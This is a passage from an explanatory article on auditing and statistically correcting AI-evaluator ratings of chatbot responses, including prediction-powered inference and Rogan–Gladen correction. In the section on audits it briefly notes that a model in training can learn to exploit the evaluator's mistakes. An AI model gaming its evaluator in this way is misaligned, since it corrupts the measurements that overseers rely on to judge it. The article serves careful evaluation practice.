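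Escalating to another model may not catch an evaluator's most confident errors. Jev gave 2,332 items its maximum confidence of 1. By the benchmarks' labels, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, and both were wrong on about 50. Some of those labels are probably mistaken, but where they are right, GPT-6 would have repeated nearly all of Jev's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern of correlated errors in cheaper models.

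A higher threshold would send more of these errors to people, along with many more items that the AI evaluator had right. In the DeepMind study, people were about 82% accurate on the sentences above the threshold, compared with about 92% for the AI evaluator. If people had rated those sentences too, they would have introduced more errors than they removed.

The better remedy is to send people a random share of the high-confidence items, whatever rating the AI evaluator gave them. This works like the audit of agreed items, except that it covers items no person has rated.

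The audit needs careful raters. If the DeepMind team had sent a random tenth of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences (164) to the same crowdworkers and used their majority label, the crowdworkers would have got about 17 more sentences wrong than the AI evaluator did. That would have erased 0.9 of the 1.6 points gained by routing. The trained fact-checkers who supplied the reference labels would have been a better choice.

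Those 164 sentences would have added 59% to the number that people had to rate, and with three trained raters per sentence, the audit would have required 492 careful ratings. It would probably have found 12 or 13 errors. If it had found 12, the team could have estimated that the AI evaluator had made between 70 and 200 confident errors, but the team would have corrected only those 12.

Showing that confident errors are rare takes more checking. To be 95% sure that they affect fewer than 1% of the accepted items, a team has to check about 300 of those items at random and find no such errors. For fewer than 0.1%, it has to check about 3,000. A company that accepts millions of AI ratings can check that many, but a set of 1,000 responses is too small.

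A small audit can still be useful if the errors it finds have something in common. If most of them concern drug doses, the team can send every response about drug doses to people, however confident the AI evaluator is. The team should also repeat the audit whenever the chatbot, the AI evaluator or the rubric changes. This is especially important during training, when a model can learn to exploit the AI evaluator's mistakes.

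## Reporting a result while disputes remain

Some disputes stay open because the budget runs out or nobody can tell which rating is right. The team may still have to report how often its chatbot fails. It can correct the overall failure rate without settling every dispute, since it only needs to know how far off the AI evaluator's ratings are on average.

### Correcting the total

Suppose that the chatbot in the invented example writes another 50,000 responses to the same kinds of prompts, and the AI evaluator fails 12% of them. No person has rated these responses, but the team has a random sample of 1,000 from the same source that the AI evaluator and the human both rated. Count a fail as 1 and a pass as 0. For any set of responses,

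human failure rate = AI failure rate + average of (human rating − AI rating).

The team can measure the first term on all 50,000 responses and the second on the 1,000. In the sample, the human rating minus the AI rating is +1 on the 20 responses that only the human failed, −1 on the 60 that only the AI evaluator failed, and 0 on the other 920. These differences average −4 percentage points, so the human would have failed about 12% − 4% = 8% of the 50,000.

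Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is right on average and that its variance has one part from each term. Here the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50,000 + 0.0784 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 points,

where 0.0784 is the variance of the gap between the two ratings. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 responses, so running the AI evaluator on millions more would hardly narrow it.

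The responses rated by both people and the AI evaluator must be a random sample. If the team used the items that routing had sent to people, the gap would describe only the responses that were hard for the AI evaluator. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this type assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier ratings, though some recent ones allow it to. In the invented example, the AI evaluator failed 10% of the sample and 12% of the 50,000. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20, so the team should check that the prompts haven't changed.

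### When the AI ratings add little

The 1,000 human ratings alone give a failure rate of 6%, plus or minus 1.5 points. That range is narrower than the corrected estimate's, even though the correction uses 50,000 more ratings. The correction widens the range because the raters disagree on 8% of responses while the human marks only 6% as failures, so the difference between their ratings varies more than the human ratings do. When failures are rare, the simple formula narrows the range only if disputes are even rarer.

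A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the AI ratings a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate on all responses − AI rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI evaluator. The best value depends on how closely the two raters' ratings correlate. Here it is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 6.7%, plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. This improves on the human ratings alone by as much as adding about 290 human ratings would. For pass-or-fail ratings, Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples.

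### The correction follows the reference label

These are all estimates of how many responses the human would have failed. If the human misses half of the bad responses, the correction reproduces that mistake.

The audit described earlier put the true number of failures in the sample at about 128, or 12.8%, compared with the AI evaluator's 10%. With the adjudicator's labels as the reference, the average gap is +2.8 points, which raises the AI evaluator's 12% for the 50,000 responses to 14.8%. The other standard lowers the same 12% by 4 points. The 14.8% estimate is also the less certain of the two, with a range of roughly 12% to 21%, because the audit found only four failures among the agreed passes it checked.

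It helps to write the correction as a chain:

12% (AI evaluator) − 4 (human minus AI) + 6.8 (adjudicator minus human) = 14.8%.

Each step moves the score towards a reference that the team trusts more but can apply to fewer items. The adjudicator's errors remain in the result because nobody has checked them.

The margin of 1.8 points doesn't include the human's errors either. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in a footnote to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that they treat human evaluation as ground truth and leave disagreement among people for later work. This makes a formula easier to develop, but reference labels can be wrong, as the recheck for *JEV-as-a-Judge* showed. Collecting more faulty labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

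### Rogan–Gladen

An older correction uses the AI evaluator's error rates instead of the average gap. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose that the AI evaluator fails a share *a* of bad responses and passes a share *b* of good ones. If a share θ of all responses is bad, the evaluator's overall failure rate is

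*w* = *a*θ + (1 − *b*)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*w* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

With the human as reference, *a* is 40/60 and *b* is 880/940. When *w* is 12%, the formula gives 9.3%, plus or minus about 3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this method is always less precise in large samples than simple prediction-powered inference.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even when failures become more common. For example, if the next batch has harder prompts and the human would fail 20% of the responses, an AI evaluator with unchanged error rates would fail 18.4%. Subtracting the old gap of 4 points gives 14.4%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%. This advantage disappears if the harder prompts also change the error rates.

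The formula becomes unstable when the AI evaluator is weak. Its denominator, *a* + *b* − 1, is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that fails good and bad responses equally often. Dividing by a small number magnifies every mistake in the measured error rates. Both evaluators in this table fail 12% of responses:

| | Strong evaluator | Weak evaluator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad responses it fails (*a*) | 95% | 30% |
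| Good responses it passes (*b*) | 95% | 90% |
| *a* + *b* − 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Estimated failure rate | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, if *b* is really 1 point higher | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| The same, if *b* is really 1 point lower | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| The same, if *b* is really 3 points lower | 4.6% | −5.9% |

A one-point mistake shifts the weak evaluator's result to 5.3% or 14.3%, depending on its direction, and a three-point mistake can produce an impossible negative rate. Tuned prediction-powered inference handles a weak evaluator better, because λ shrinks towards zero as the evaluator gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human ratings.

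Lee and colleagues also asked when a team should skip the AI evaluator and use its human ratings to estimate the failure rate directly. By their formula, if half of the responses are bad, an evaluator that is equally accurate on good and bad responses has to be right about 85% of the time before the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than the direct one. If only 10% are bad, it has to be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven AI evaluators they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

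### Comparing two systems

Teams often want to know which of two models is better, and it is tempting to measure the AI evaluator's error rates once and use them for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

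| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw AI ratings | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw ratings put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the error much larger, though the result still looked certain. Mistral Large judged both models' answers poorly, but it was much worse on Gemma's, with *a* + *b* − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model, but its interval excluded the true difference.

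A team could have detected this problem in advance by measuring *a* and *b* separately for each model. That requires human labels for both models, which removes much of the reduction in labelling that made shared error rates attractive. The check can also miss the problem. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's measured quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the measured error rates for every model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when the rates look bad. Trying several formulas and keeping the most favourable result would defeat the purpose of this reporting.

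### Majority vote, minority veto and regression

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting among several AI evaluators removes their bias, using feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote the feedback, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled all the comments by six of the models and judged 86.5% to 95.4% of them valid, depending on the model. The AI evaluators were very lenient, typically accepting more than 96% of valid comments but rejecting fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

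The researchers compared three ways of estimating each model's share of valid comments:

- A majority vote called a comment valid if at least eight of the 14 evaluators did.
- A minority veto called it invalid if at least four evaluators did.
- A regression estimated every model's share of valid comments together with every evaluator's error rates. It used the same relationship as Rogan–Gladen, applied to all 196 pairs of a model and an evaluator, and human labels to anchor the results.

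| Method | Reported error, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Worst single AI evaluator | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing ratings | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, before and after repair | 4.4 and 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from missing AI ratings. Nearly 10% were missing, often because an evaluator had returned them in the wrong format, and each missing rating made it harder for a comment to collect eight "valid" votes.

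The regression needed human labels because, without them, it could fit the evaluators' shared leniency by overestimating the quality of the feedback. With one human-labelled set, it did about as well as the best veto. With five sets, the researchers tested it on the sixth model and repeated this for each model in turn.

The regression's advantage over the veto is smaller than the table suggests. The regression's 1.2 points is the average of six errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The six models were also so similar that guessing each was as good as the average of the other five, without any AI evaluators, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The veto benefited from the human labels, which the researchers acknowledge using to choose its threshold of four votes. The study covers only one task, and the regression assumes that an evaluator's error rates are the same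 for every model, which was false in Fiedler's biology test.

The veto also shows that an overall rate can be nearly right even when individual labels are wrong. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, about 75 would be invalid, and the veto would reject 23 of those along with 42 valid ones. It would therefore put the invalid rate at about 6.5% instead of 7.5%, because the 42 valid comments it wrongly rejects nearly offset the 52 invalid ones it misses. A teacher who used the veto to remove bad feedback would delete more good comments than bad ones and leave most of the bad ones in place.

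### What researchers usually leave out

Readers can't judge any of these corrections unless the team explains how it handled disagreements, and most researchers don't. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers that used people to evaluate long-form text, all from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times cited this analysis.

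About 30% of the papers described how they resolved disagreements. Among these, the most common method was a majority vote (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and a consensus process (17%). Of all the papers, 46% reported how well raters agreed, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. The typical paper reported seven of 20 details that would help someone repeat the evaluation. Reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human ratings to test AI evaluators, even though their conclusions depend on those ratings.

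These figures are probably generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague. But some details don't apply to every study. A paper with a single rater, for example, has no disagreements to resolve. The coding was also hard. In a test on five papers, the annotators agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper's sample paragraph showing good reporting gives different figures for its yes-or-no questions, 73% and 0.54.

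Reports also need to state the exact rule used, because researchers don't agree on what counts as resolving a disagreement. Mei and colleagues count averaging as a resolution, while the coding instructions for *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), another audit of annotation practices, put averaged ratings under "None".

### What a report should contain

A useful report lets readers redo the calculation with a different standard. For the invented chatbot, it could fit in a short table:

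| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected ratings | Both fail 40, only the AI evaluator fails 60, only the human fails 20, both pass 880 |
| How the team chose the sample | 1,000 responses at random from the same source as the 50,000 |
| Rule for disputes, with the date the team set it | An adjudicator rates all 80 blind, plus all 40 joint fails and a random 88 of the joint passes |
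| Who had the final say | A named specialist who didn't work on the chatbot |
| Raw AI failure rate on the 50,000 | 12% |
| Corrected to the human's standard | 8%, plus or minus 1.8 points |
| Corrected to the adjudicator's standard | 14.8%, with a range of about 12% to 21% |

The date matters because a team that chooses its rule after seeing the ratings can choose the result. In this example, the company could advertise a failure rate of 8% or 14.8%, each from a legitimate formula. It should choose its main standard before anyone calculates either figure, then publish both. Tallam adds that buyers should ask when the company last refreshed its reference labels with recent traffic. A valid correction formula can still rely on outdated error rates.

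### Counting unresolved items both ways

If the adjudicator can't settle some disputes, the team can calculate the result twice, first counting every unresolved item as a pass and then counting every one as a fail. Dropping those items would make the remaining data look cleaner than the chatbot's real output, and forcing a decision would hide the doubt.

Suppose the adjudicator confirms 40 of the 80 disputed responses as failures, accepts 20 and can't decide about the other 20. According to the audit, the agreed responses contribute 78 failures. The total is 118 if all the undecided responses pass and 138 if they all fail. Correcting for the 50,000 further responses gives a failure rate between 13.8% and 15.8%.

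The team should report this range separately from the confidence interval because they reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Rating more responses would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't settle these 20 or others like them. If some responses have no single correct rating, the range may be the most accurate answer available.

Counting both ways also shows whether the unresolved items matter to a decision. If the company has promised a failure rate below 10%, both 13.8% and 15.8% are too high, so there is little reason to review those 20 responses further. The company's choice of who has the final say matters far more here, because switching to the human's standard would lower the estimate to 8%, within the limit.

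### Checking whether the ranking survives

A ranking can be secure even when the scores behind it are not. Suppose that the same raters judge 1,000 responses from each of three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Both raters fail | Disputed | Failure rate if disputes pass | Failure rate if disputes fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 80 | 4% | 12% |
| B | 70 | 20 | 7% | 9% |
| C | 130 | 10 | 13% | 14% |

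Chatbot A beats C however the disputes turn out, because A's worst possible result is better than C's best. The order of A and B depends on the disputes, so the team should report it as unsettled. To settle it, the team should adjudicate A's disputes first, since A has four times as many as B. When comparing two chatbots, the team has to let disputes go against one and in favour of the other, because counting every dispute as a fail for all three would assume that they all turn out the same way.

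The table counts the agreed ratings as correct, but the audit showed that this is unsafe. If both raters are more lenient towards C's fluent style, C has more failures than the table shows and its true position is even worse. The same leniency towards A, however, could reverse the order of A and C. The team therefore needs to audit some agreed passes from each chatbot.

The company should also repeat the ranking with different AI evaluators and different assumptions about their errors. Vossler and colleagues don't let an AI evaluator score models from its own family, to keep it from favouring them. If model A leads only when the evaluator is a model from the same company, the company shouldn't claim A is better.
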